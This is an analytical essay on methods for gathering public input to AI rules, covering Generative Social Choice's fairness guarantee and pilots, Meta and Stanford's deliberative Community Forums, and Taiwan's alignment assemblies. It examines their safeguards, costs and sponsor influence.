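The equal groups prevent a minority from taking over the slate. Suppose two-thirds of people hold one view, one-third hold another, and the slate has three statements. A slate with two statements for the minority and one for the majority would satisfy an older standard, justified representation, because everyone in the majority would still like one statement. Under BJR, only a third of the people can be matched to that statement, so the rest of the majority has grounds for complaint.

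BJR is weaker than it may sound, because one satisfied member is enough to invalidate a coalition's objection. With 100 people and five statements, 20 people might love a statement missing from the slate. If one of them is matched to a statement they like just as much, BJR can hold even though the other 19 are badly matched. It also guarantees nothing to groups smaller than *n*/*k*.

### Choosing two statements for six people

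The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. It finds the statement that some group of *n*/*k* people would rate most highly, where the group's rating is that of its least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the slate, sets the group aside as represented, and repeats with the remaining people.

In this invented example, two statements about a chatbot's memory must represent six people, so each statement should represent three of them. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and for simplicity there are only three statements to choose from.

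| Person | A: store nothing | B: ask before storing | C: remember everything useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the first round, the third-highest rating is 4 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C, so A wins and represents persons 1, 2 and 3. In the second round, the lowest rating among the remaining three people is 0 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so C wins. The slate is A and C.

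Choosing by total score would instead have produced a slate of B and A, because B has 15 points, A has 13 and C has 11. Persons 4, 5 and 6 would then have had a valid complaint, because each of them rates C at 3 or more and both A and B at 2 or less.

A short proof shows that the procedure always satisfies BJR. Suppose a coalition of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some statement *α* at *θ* or higher. At the start of the first round in which the procedure sets one of them aside, the whole coalition remains, so *α* is available and enough people would rate it at *θ* or higher. The procedure chooses a statement that does at least as well as *α*, so the member it sets aside rates their assigned statement at *θ* or higher. This satisfies BJR for the coalition.

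The argument doesn't depend on who thought of *α*, so the guarantee covers even statements that no participant or model has written, which an ordinary vote on a list can't do. But it assumes that the generative query searches all possible statements and that the discriminative query never gets a rating wrong.

### When the model can't read everyone

A generative query may have to take in every participant's opinions at once, but models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee BJR if the model can consider only 16 people at a time. In their proof, everybody likes one popular statement, and every possible set of 16 people also has a niche statement that only they like. When a query covers any 16 people, the model may return their niche statement instead of the popular one. Five niche statements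 satisfy at most 80 people, so at least 20 are left without a statement they like, even though the popular one would have satisfied them all.

Real opinions are unlikely to be so perverse. If they have some structure, a random sample of participants is enough for each generative query, and the sample's size doesn't depend on how many people take part. The VC dimension, *d*, a concept from machine learning theory, measures this structure. Here it is the size of the largest set of people for which every subset has some statement that its members, and nobody else in the set, would rate above a certain level. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements closer to their own position, *d* is 4. To satisfy BJR with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample has to grow in proportion to *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)). The method could therefore serve a whole country in principle, but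 the theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of that expression, and doubling the number of statements, *k*, multiplies the sample by at least 16.

With only 100 participants, the team used a simpler method, in which a model summarized each person's answers so that they all fitted into one prompt. GPT-4 then drafted statements from these summaries, while the discriminative queries used the full answers. The theorem doesn't include the summarizing step.

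### The pilot on chatbot personalisation

For OpenAI's programme, Fish and colleagues ran a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. On 1 and 2 November 2023 they surveyed 100 US residents recruited through Prolific, balanced by age, gender and race. Participants read some background, reacted to three scenarios, and wrote about the rules they wanted and the best arguments for and against them. They then rated six example statements, which GPT-4 had written without seeing anyone's answers. This order meant that participants gave their own views before seeing the model's wording.

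Four of the five statements in the slate were about privacy and giving users control of their data, and the fifth was about avoiding false information. The team checked this split by hand against the original answers. Of the 100 participants, 72 mentioned privacy or user control, so four statements out of five is a reasonable share. Truthfulness came up in 48 answers, but 32 of these also mentioned privacy or control. The other 16 raised truthfulness but neither privacy nor control, which is close to the 20 people that one statement should represent.

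In the next step, which used no model, a new sample of 100 people, balanced in the same way, rated the five statements, and the team matched 20 people to each statement. Seventy-five people rated their matched statement as capturing their opinion "perfectly", and another 18 chose "mostly".

The figure of 93 out of 100 has two weaknesses. First, it is based on how each person rated their own statement out of the five, and nobody rated another one higher. Few people would object to all five, because one is that a chatbot should not mislead its users. Second, the team did not compare the five statements with another set, so a far simpler method might have scored just as well.

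The study's materials may well have steered people towards privacy, although Fish and colleagues think they did not. In one scenario, a chatbot concluded from earlier conversations that a user suffered from depression, and in another it suspected that a user was pregnant. The new participants did not see these scenarios, but they read the same background text, which mentioned that a chatbot might know where people live and how old they are, so their answers can't show whether that text influenced people.

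Only seven people felt "somewhat" represented or less. Four of them did not trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. This opinion is awkward for a developer, and the slate doesn't include it. The omission doesn't violate BJR, which would entitle four people out of 100 to a statement only if the slate had at least 25 statements.

### The pilot on abortion

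The March 2025 version of the paper reports a second pilot, held on 8 and 9 August 2024 with GPT-4o. It was about abortion policy, so it produced no rules for AI, but it tested the method on a question that divides Americans much more deeply than the first pilot's. Another 100 US residents described their position, including a three-sentence summary, and rated five sample summaries on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The procedure again produced five statements.

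In a fresh sample of 100, 84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the procedure's slate, the top two levels. A slate that GPT-4o wrote without the procedure scored 78. This comparison fills the biggest gap in the first pilot, but the difference of six is modest and, with 100 people, could easily be chance. The small difference also suggests that the high rating came mostly from GPT-4o's general ability to describe American opinion on abortion, and only a little from the procedure.

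The ratings also provide a test of the guarantee that does not rely on the model. If the team matched people in groups of 20, as it had in the first pilot, a coalition needs at least 20 members to have a complaint. Only 16 people rated their statement below "excellently", so no coalition in the sample could complain about the absence of a statement that its members would have rated "excellently". A complaint could come only from at least 20 people who would all have rated some missing statement "exceptionally". The argument is less secure for the country as a whole, because it requires more than 80 per cent of people to rate their statement at least "excellently", and the sample's figure of 84 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points.

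Generative Social Choice makes the best use of a fresh sample of any of OpenAI's grant projects. The final vote in Collective Dialogues could not show whether people wanted a rule that was missing. In Generative Social Choice, the definition of fairness sets how large a neglected group must be to count as a violation, and a high enough score rules out most such groups.

### What the pilots cost

The survey on abortion took a median of 26 minutes and offered a $1 bonus. Figures for the base pay and the cost of the model are missing. In the first pilot, the team aimed to pay $10 to $15 an hour and promised a $2 bonus for thoughtful answers. At that rate, paying 100 people for 26 minutes each would cost about $430 to $650 before bonuses. The fresh sample in the first pilot had less to do, with only five statements to rate and explain.

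The one published figure for the cost of using the model, from 2023, comes from a side experiment that compared ways of generating statements. Its 8,000 discriminative queries cost about $500, or 6 cents each. Based on the team's description of its method, producing the slate on personalisation took at most 3,100 such queries, for an estimated cost of about $190, excluding drafting. Model prices soon fell, but the team had already limited its experiments because of the expense.

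### Where the circularity goes

Under the theorem's procedure, organisers have less discretion than in most pilots. They set the question, the survey and the number of statements, and a fixed rule then selects the slate, with no facilitator deciding which clauses to keep. The mediator's remaining influence lies mainly in the two queries. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models in such systems both write the collective statements and infer the ratings used to choose among them. The Habermas Machine also uses predicted rankings in a simulated election.

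In the example with six people, suppose the model underrates statement C and predicts that persons 4, 5 and 6 would each give it a 1. B then wins the second round with a 2. According to the real ratings, half the group has been denied the statement it wanted. But anyone who checked the slate with the same model would conclude that it was fair, because nobody has a complaint under the predicted ratings.

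Errors do this kind of damage when they affect some opinions more than others. But if the model halved every rating in the table, the slate would stay the same, because the procedure only compares ratings with one another. This matters in practice because the first pilot's predictions leaned towards the middle of the scale.

In an intermediate version of the paper, Fish and colleagues argue that dividing the model's work into precisely defined subtasks makes it easier to evaluate. This is true of the discriminative query. In the first pilot, they hid one of each person's six ratings, had GPT-4 predict it from the other five and the written answers, and repeated this for all 600 ratings. Predictions were typically within one level of the actual rating on a five-level scale. In the abortion pilot, the average error was 0.93 on a seven-level scale, and the model put 86.7 per cent of pairs in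 the right order. These are good scores for predicting a stranger's opinion, but averages can hide a consistent error about a minority. Fish and colleagues say researchers should study models' biases against groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the method for high-stakes decisions.

"Generative Social Choice" took one precaution in 2023 by using the base version of GPT-4 for predictions, which had not been trained on human feedback to behave like an assistant. The reasons were partly technical, but the paper also cited research showing that such training tilts a model towards the opinions of certain groups.

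The generative query is much harder to test, because nobody knows the best possible statement. A single prompt worked poorly because GPT-4's answers changed with the wording and the order in which people were described, and the statements it wrote for large groups were bland. The team therefore generated several candidates from different sets of people, often a randomly chosen person and those predicted to agree with them most, and kept the candidate with the best predicted ratings. In the personalisation slate, three of the statements came from prompts describing six people each and one from a prompt describing eleven. Most other participants affected those four statements only through GPT-4's predictions of their ratings.

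The discriminative query's predictions were also used to grade the candidates, so any blind spot in them would carry over into tests of the generative query. Fish and colleagues suggest a much stronger safeguard. They would replace each generative query with a round in which both people and models propose statements and participants vote. That would make the process slower and harder to scale, and speed and scale were the main reasons for using a model. They also warn that they have not protected the system against participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers.

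### A guarantee that allows for errors

The original proof does not cover a model that is only nearly right. In the follow-up *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a version for imperfect queries, using a modified procedure. If every predicted rating is within *β* levels of the truth, and the generative query is otherwise perfect, a coalition is guaranteed protection only against losses of more than 2*β* levels. The factor of two arises because the model can overrate the statement people get and underrate the one they wanted. With *β* = 1 on the scale from the abortion pilot, people who could have had a statement they would rate "excellently" might get one they would rate only "well". With an average error of 0.93, some errors are probably larger than 1, so the real guarantee would be weaker still.

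Drafting errors increase the size a group needs to be sure of protection. If the model's statements attract at least 80 per cent as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group needs 25 members out of 100 instead of 20. Boehmer and colleagues show that no procedure could do better on the ratings, and that theirs is close to the best possible on group size. The procedure can be run without measuring the model's errors. But calculating its guarantee in a particular case requires the size of those errors, and the drafting error can't be measured for the same reason that the generative query is hard to test.

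### Dropping the survey

Boehmer and colleagues also built PROSE, a system that needs no special survey. Its inputs are text people have already written and a limit on the slate's total length. According to their conference slides, any given percentage of users should control about the same percentage of the words. An opinion held by nine people out of ten, for example, should fill about nine-tenths of the slate.

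The researchers tested the method on patients' reviews of birth control and obesity drugs, with 80 reviewers in each set, and on comments by 41 people in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Participants didn't have to do anything extra, but the model had much less information about them than in the earlier pilots, where it had long answers and example ratings from each person.

Boehmer and colleagues considered it infeasible to have the reviewers and residents rate the result for these datasets, so they had GPT-4o score the statements instead, using a different prompt that made it reason step by step. The table gives the average score on a scale from 1 to 6 and the share of alternative statements that revealed a breach of BJR, adapted for length, in PROSE's slate.

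| Opinions | PROSE | GPT-4o, shown the opinions | GPT-4o, told only the topic | Alternatives revealing a breach by PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, evenly spread ratings | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 | 19% |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 | 14% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 | 10% |
| Bowling Green comments | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 | 5% |

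PROSE had the highest average every time, so its procedure probably adds something beyond a single request to GPT-4o. The obesity results are a reason for caution, though, because GPT-4o scored 3.15 without being given any reviews, better than when it was given them all and not far behind PROSE. GPT-4o may already have been able to predict patients' views well, or a model rating on patients' behalf may tend to give high scores to what the same model generates as patients' views. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the patients.

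Boehmer and colleagues used a separate prompt for scoring so that PROSE would not be evaluated with its own internal ratings, and they report that the two sets of ratings correlate only weakly. This makes the test more independent, but both prompts are supposed to predict the same people's opinions, so if they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong.

The 26-minute survey was a burden, but its ratings showed how accurate the predictions were. Without the survey, PROSE has no direct check on how well it predicts people's views. A city using PROSE on existing comments could restore much of that check by asking 100 residents to rate the finished slate, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at the first pilot's rates of pay.

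## Meta's Community Forums: surveys before and after discussion

Meta's Community Forums are deliberative polls, in which participants answer the same survey questions before and after a weekend of study and discussion. Unlike Generative Social Choice, the forums don't use a language model to write statements or predict how people would rate them. The results are numbers, so nobody has to put the public's view into words. But someone has to write the questions, and Meta helped choose what they covered.

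Meta has held two forums on generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in October 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The second, in October 2024, involved 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov first surveyed 16,344 people. About a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them at random and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group.

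According to Democracy Technologies, a publication that sent an observer, participants received a 50-page information pack and attended two sessions of about three hours. In each session they discussed proposals in small groups, then questioned a panel of six experts. Afterwards they took the survey again, rating most proposals from 0 to 10.

Fixed questions are a strong safeguard against distortion because no mediator summarises or rewrites the answers, but participants can't add answers that aren't listed. Polis users who dislike every seed statement can write their own, whereas the organisers of Meta's forum wrote all 38 proposals.

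The number of proposals also left little time to discuss each one. The platform scheduled 3.8 hours of small-group discussion, and its usual allowances for instructions and for drafting questions to the experts would have taken about 80 minutes of that. This would have left just under four minutes per proposal, or about 45 seconds each for five speakers.

The advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials also supplied many of the experts, so the two safeguards were not fully independent. If the committee overlooked something, the expert panel may have overlooked it too. The organisers had to find and brief these people, and participants had 50 pages to read, but the published accounts don't include the committee's hours or any fees.

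### What the automated moderator does

The moderator in these discussions, which Meta describes as "AI-moderated", consists mostly of timers and simple rules. The platform's developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), give the fullest account in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Taiwan's digital ministry used the same platform for its 2024 assembly.

Participants click a button to join a visible queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software shows everyone a written prompt, and it privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. The group can vote to move to the next topic. Otherwise, the software moves the group on once the topic has used 120 per cent of its allotted time, or 100 per cent for the last topic.

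AI transcribes the speech, scores it for abusive language and tracks which of the agenda's arguments the group has discussed. Human supervisors decide what to do about abuse. The AI moderator does not give opinions, summarise the discussion, correct false statements or look for consensus. Participants don't vote on anything it writes, so it can't directly distort the survey results.

The automated moderator can influence which arguments people hear. Some of its prompts name the argument that the group has discussed least and ask a participant what they think of it. This helps groups to consider both sides, but the software chooses only from arguments that the organisers approved in advance, so it never prompts anyone to discuss a new objection raised by a participant.

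The platform skips some prompts at random, which lets researchers measure whether prompts make people speak. They could use the same random skips to test whether naming an argument changes opinions. This would require no extra effort from participants, but a single prompt probably has a small effect that would take a lot of data to detect.

The observer from Democracy Technologies saw some practical problems. Many participants didn't realise they could end their turn early, so groups sat in silence until the timer ran out. A human moderator could have stepped in. Some people kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts.

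### Who chose the questions for the experts

At the end of each discussion, participants proposed questions for the experts, ranked them, edited them and voted for two. The groups produced far more questions than a panel could answer, so someone had to choose among them. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a human moderator did this in past deliberations on the platform. The platform had no AI tool for this until April 2025, after both forums on generative AI.

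De and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, tested how well the moderators had chosen questions, using a standard related to the fairness standard in Generative Social Choice. If 100 people can ask five questions between them, no group of 20 should all prefer the same other question to everything on the list. To estimate a person's interest in a question, the team used a language model to measure its similarity to the one that person had proposed.

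Two automated methods generally represented participants better than the moderators had: an algorithm that picked from participants' own questions, and a language model that wrote new questions summarising theirs. The team designed the algorithm to maximise the score used in the test, so its success is unsurprising, but the language model did not consistently beat it. An organiser worried about circularity can therefore use the algorithm and keep participants' own wording, with little or no loss of representation.

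No language model seems to have summarised the discussions for either forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that Meta's AI experts had just begun research with the lab on using AI to collect themes from discussions. If this becomes routine, the forums will lose some of their protection against distortion, because Meta receives the themes along with the survey results.

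### Automated and human moderators compared

The platform's developers first compared it with human moderation using a Japanese deliberative poll. Online participants without a human moderator were about as satisfied as those at an earlier in-person event on a very similar topic, and speaking turns were about as evenly distributed (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Polarization*). This is encouraging, but the two events differed in more than their moderators, and participants can be satisfied even if they were steered.

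A Finnish experiment in 2023 provides better evidence. Gelauff and colleagues report that researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on ordinary video calls with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Comparing the two online groups separates the effect of the moderator from the effect of meeting online, which the Japanese comparison could not do. A later experiment in Nepal, using only audio, had mostly the same results.

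The Finnish participants discussed drug policy and motoring taxes, topics in which the platform's makers had no obvious stake. The result suggests that the automated moderator is not unusually persuasive. It provides little evidence about the effect of the briefing materials or the choice of questions, which give a sponsor much more opportunity to influence a forum.

Automating moderation saved less money than one might expect at this scale. The 2023 forum used 328 hours of room time, so human moderators would have cost $16,400 at an assumed $50 an hour, plus recruitment and training in four languages. Stanford automated moderation because it wanted to run far larger events. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, told Stanford HAI that training thousands of human moderators would be too hard.

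### Did the forum change Americans' minds?

The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 per cent before the 2023 forum to 54.4 per cent afterwards. Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, put the rise in positive views first among the findings in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Meta builds AI, so it has an obvious interest in this result.

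Chang and colleagues give no control figure for the question, so it is unclear how much of the 4.6-point rise came from the forum. If the control group's figure had risen by three points, the forum's effect would be only 1.6 points. The share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose between the surveys, from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent. Some of the new enthusiasm may therefore have come from using chatbots, a form of circularity that a briefing committee could not prevent.

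However, the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3 to 69.0 per cent, so participants did not simply become more favourable to AI. A purely promotional event would be unlikely to produce that increase.

Chang and colleagues do publish control figures for the proposals. They subtract the control group's change from the participants' change and treat the difference as the effect of the forum. The table shows Americans' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants' final rating in the third row was calculated from the other published figures.

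| Proposal | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 5.11, 4.15 | 5.14, 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 6.98, 7.50 | 7.49, 7.50 | +0.51 |
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or major press | 6.41, 6.76 | 6.96, 6.76 | +0.55 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 6.87, 6.96 | 7.18, 7.27 | 0.00 |
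| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 5.56, 5.66 | 5.35, 5.74 | −0.30 |

The first three effects are statistically significant, but only the first is convincing. On that question, the two groups started almost level, and the participants then turned much more strongly than the other group against using people's conversations without telling them. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the forum had steered people toward views convenient for Meta.

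In the second and third rows, participants started about half a point below the control group and finished level with it. The discussion may have persuaded them, or their first answers may have been low by chance and their second answers more typical. The only other significant effect among Americans, on how often a chatbot should identify itself, also narrowed a gap that existed before the forum.

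Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons were significant, while chance would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, though the evidence is weakest for the United States.

Meta's own summary also fits poorly with the control figures. Broxmeyer wrote that agreement with using past conversations, as long as people are informed, "rose as a result of the deliberations". The share in favour rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. In the United States, the average rating rose by 0.09 in both the discussion and control groups, so the estimated effect was zero. Only Spain had a significant effect. Readers can check Meta's claim because Stanford published the full tables. This makes separate reporting one of the forum's more useful safeguards, although the reports came out about six months after each event.

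### What a control group reveals and what it misses

People often change their answers when they take a survey twice, even if nothing has happened in between. Goyal and colleagues measured these changes in 2023 with Kendall's τ, which compares the order in which a survey ranks people before and after. A τ of 1 means that every pair of people stayed in the same order, and 0 means that half the pairs swapped. The median was 0.385 in the control group and 0.327 among participants, so about 31 of every 100 pairs swapped without deliberation and about 34 with it. Without a control group, the organisers might have attributed all 34 swaps to the forum.

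The control group took no part in the event, so comparing it with the participants can't separate the effect of Meta's information from that of the discussion. Adding a third group that only read the briefing could separate them. A fourth group that only read a briefing by Meta's critics would show how much the choice of author matters. Each added group would need a few hundred more people per country, but no discussion rooms or experts.

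An earlier poll on the same platform, held in 2021 and involving US colleges, hints that discussion matters. Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to code 6,232 statements from it. Opinions shifted towards the side that got more support in the room, even among people who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples or anecdotes. But the briefing could still have caused the shift, because it may have already convinced people before they spoke in favour of a proposal.

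A control group also doesn't correct for slanted questions. The three proposals in the table about past conversations all ask about using them "to offer the best user experience", which mentions a benefit and no risk. If that phrase raises everyone's rating by a point, the subtraction removes it, and the estimated effect of the forum is accurate. But the level of support that Meta reports would still be a point too high. Asking a random half of each group a more neutral version would reveal the slant with almost no extra work.

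Finally, the comparison depends on the two groups being alike. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to the forum took part and completed the second survey, compared with 74 per cent of the control group. The forum took up a weekend, so the people who attended were probably more interested in the subject than those who only answered surveys. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began, when about two would be expected by chance. The largest of these differences, 1.1 points, was bigger than any effect Chang and colleagues found in Germany, though they regard the differences as small.

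### Hours, pay and attrition

The headcounts and scheduled hours below are published figures. The averages are calculated by dividing the hours that Gelauff and colleagues recorded people actually spending in discussion rooms by the number of people assigned to a room.

| Forum | Participants | Scheduled discussion | Average time in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 | 3.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
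| AI agents, October 2024 | 887 | 3.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| AI agents, with other companies, November 2025 | 503 | 2.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | 550 | 5.0 hours | 1.7 hours |

Most of the attrition in 2023 happened before the discussions began. Of the 1,602 people who were assigned to a room, 1,545 are in the final results, a loss of under 4 per cent. But the average participant spent only about half of the scheduled time in discussion, so many must have missed sessions or left early. The estimated effects may therefore understate the effects of full attendance. Speaking time was also limited, since two hours shared equally among about ten people gives each person at most 12 minutes.

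Stanford paid participants what Goyal and colleagues call "reasonable monetary compensation". Neither the amount nor the total budget has been published. At the $12 to $15 an hour that Collective Dialogues paid, six hours' attendance by all 1,545 people would have cost between $111,000 and $139,000. Collective Dialogues spent about $10,400 per run on recruitment. Meta also offers participants help with technology, internet access and childcare, which removes some barriers to taking part but adds to the cost.

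The control group was probably the cheapest major safeguard to run, because its members only answered two surveys. Chang and colleagues report that the 2024 control group had 1,033 people, more than the forum itself.

### Meta's questions and Meta's decisions

Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics of the 2023 forum with Stanford, and Meta chose the countries. None of the 36 proposals in the control comparison covers whether Meta should use people's conversations for advertising, whether it should build companion chatbots at all, or who should make the rules. Participants could raise these questions in discussion, but the survey had no place to record their views on them.

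The framing was more restrictive in 2024. One of the two guiding questions was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences", which presupposes that they should. Participants supported agents that remember past conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, and agents that respond to emotional cues. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these regions broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". That may well be true, but much of this conclusion was already contained in the wording of the question.

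Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments also set a "ceiling" on deliberation before anyone has chosen the experts or participants. Bacchi (2024), in *Citizens assemblies and WPR some thoughts*, similarly argues that the recommendations of deliberative forums in general reflect how organisers framed the problem. Both objections apply beyond Meta, but voters can at least punish a government that asks the wrong question or ignores the answer, while Meta's participants have no comparable power over the company.

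Meta did not commit in advance to acting on the 2023 results. Democracy Technologies found that some participants were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to their answers. When the results came out, Broxmeyer said only that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings and that these could help them plan future work.

After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results and agreed to support independent researchers who would analyse the data. Stanford promised to hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022. Meta says the forums inform its products and policies, and that the effects can take time because the questions are long-term. Its overview, last updated in March 2026, describes one product change. The 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse "played a direct role" in Meta's decision to add mute assist, a form of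 automatic speech detection, to public spaces in its virtual world Horizon.

Answers to a long-term question about principles are hard to trace to a product, so Meta may have used them even though there is no similar example for chatbots. Without such an example, however, outsiders can't tell whether Meta followed the advice or only cited the parts that matched its plans. Meta could publish a list of the proposals, marking each as adopted, rejected or undecided and giving a reason. This would take its staff some time but require nothing more from participants.

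*DeliberationBench* (2026) treats Stanford's deliberative polls as the standard for acceptable influence by language models. It compares how models change users' opinions with how the polls changed participants' opinions. One of the polls is about how people and AI interact. If that poll's questions or briefing favoured a company's view, a model that pushed users towards that view would score well.

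### Forums with other companies

In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents with 503 participants from India and the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project advised the companies, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about complex medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that participants preferred telling an agent about their culture directly to having it guess from their location or language.

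Having six sponsors makes it harder for one company to tilt the agenda towards its own product, but it does less to limit the influence of interests the companies share. One guiding question was where users see the most value in AI agents, whereas a forum run by consumer groups might have started with the dangers users see.

The platform also had a fault at the time, which lasted from February 2025 to February 2026. Participants never saw the prompts to speak, but the software logged them as shown, so anyone using the logs to study the prompts' effect would have been misled. The fault removed one way for the moderator to influence the discussion, but also a safeguard against a few people dominating it.

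Meta says its forum on wearables, held the same month, asked who should decide the rules or norms for the technology. The 2023 survey had no proposal on this. The question lets participants say that the company shouldn't decide, though asking it doesn't oblige Meta to share that power.

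## Taiwan's alignment assemblies: a government deliberation with an automated moderator

Taiwan's government consulted the public about AI before Meta held its first forum on it, starting with volunteers and human facilitators. In May 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced that it had joined the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies", public discussions meant to bring AI into line with people's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI were also partners.

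That summer, 403 people cast 8,591 votes in a Polis poll on how Taiwan should use and regulate generative AI. Workshops followed in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September, with 95 attendees in total, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Each workshop had six tables, on subjects from intellectual property to the government's own use of AI. Two human facilitators at each table summed up what people had said and turned it into suggestions.

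This left plenty of room for human influence. The organisers, from National Chengchi University, had participants sort their solutions into laws, strategies and competitions. These categories are unusual for a discussion about the future of society, but they make more sense given that most participants came from the ministry's Ideathon, an ideas contest, and that the organisers wanted material for the next one. The other participants were invited experts. More than 60 per cent of all participants worked in digital technology or design, and the organisers advised paying more attention to representativeness in future.

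The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* describes a plan to adjust a Taiwanese language model using the discussions. The following April, Tang told AI companies that the vote and the workshops had produced a constitution for TAIDE, the government's model, according to the ministry's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Unlike the workshop transcripts Tang has mentioned elsewhere, a constitution requires someone to choose what goes into it, and Tang didn't tell the companies who had made those choices.

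### Who answered the text messages

For the assembly of 23 March 2024, the ministry replaced volunteers with a random draw. It texted invitations to 200,000 random phone numbers, using the government-only short code 111 so that people would know the invitation was genuine. About 170,000 messages arrived, Tang said in a conversation with British policy consultants transcribed by archive.tw (2024). The ministry received 1,760 valid replies, about 1 per cent of the messages delivered. The organisers then selected a sample from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and place of residence.

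Gelauff and colleagues list 468 people who had a place in a discussion room, and the ministry counted 447 who attended both sessions. The ministry's report also gives a figure of 436. According to Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, this is the number who stayed throughout and completed both surveys.

Random invitation prevents a ministry from filling the rooms with its allies, but it does much less to prevent self-selection when 99 people in 100 don't reply. About 88 per cent of the participants had at least a college degree, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of 53.6 per cent, the national figure for workers. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which can't correct for education or occupation. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025),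 Tang writes that the participants also mirrored the population by education and occupation, but the ministry's figures contradict this.

The number of participants from the digital industry is also unclear. Tang told the companies there were 120. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs counts 104 among the 436 people it analysed. It also mentions 12 practitioner groups out of 44 and, elsewhere, about 50 professionals in five groups. These figures could all be right. The organisers recruited the 50 separately, by sending the survey link to digital and news media companies or through online social networks, and other practitioners could have joined through the text messages. Twelve groups of ten would make 120 people, of whom 104 would have finished both surveys.

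If so, dozens of participants did not come from the random draw, a fact Tang's accounts omit. Practitioners were sensibly seated in their own groups, which stopped them from dominating discussions with everyone else, but they still made up 24 per cent of the people whose answers the ministry analysed.

### The rule that AI only facilitates

Participants discussed whether large platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. They also discussed how platforms should use AI to analyse new threats from false information and to help users maintain, and raise standards for, "information integrity". Researchers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which the ministry had commissioned to run the event, wrote the briefing and the arguments for and against each option. Seven scholars reviewed the material in February and also recommended experts for the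 panel, so the two checks overlapped, as at Meta's forum.

Tang (2026) told Canada's Senate, in *A Good Enough Ancestor*, that AI only facilitated the discussions and that participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could "bubble up". This rule would be a strong safeguard against a mediator that favours fringe ideas, but it would also be very strict. If each of the nine had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, an idea would pass only 39 per cent of the time.

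The ministry and Stanford describe a looser process. Gelauff and colleagues explain that participants on the Stanford platform exchange views without having to reach a consensus or persuade one another. Each group's output was two questions for the experts. The policy options in the survey didn't need any group's approval, because the organisers had written them beforehand, as at Meta's forums.

The first half of Tang's rule holds up better, because Taiwan used the same automated moderator as Meta, and it doesn't write proposals or summarise the discussion. Tang has compared it to a "glorified chess clock", which is a roughly accurate description of the software inside the rooms.

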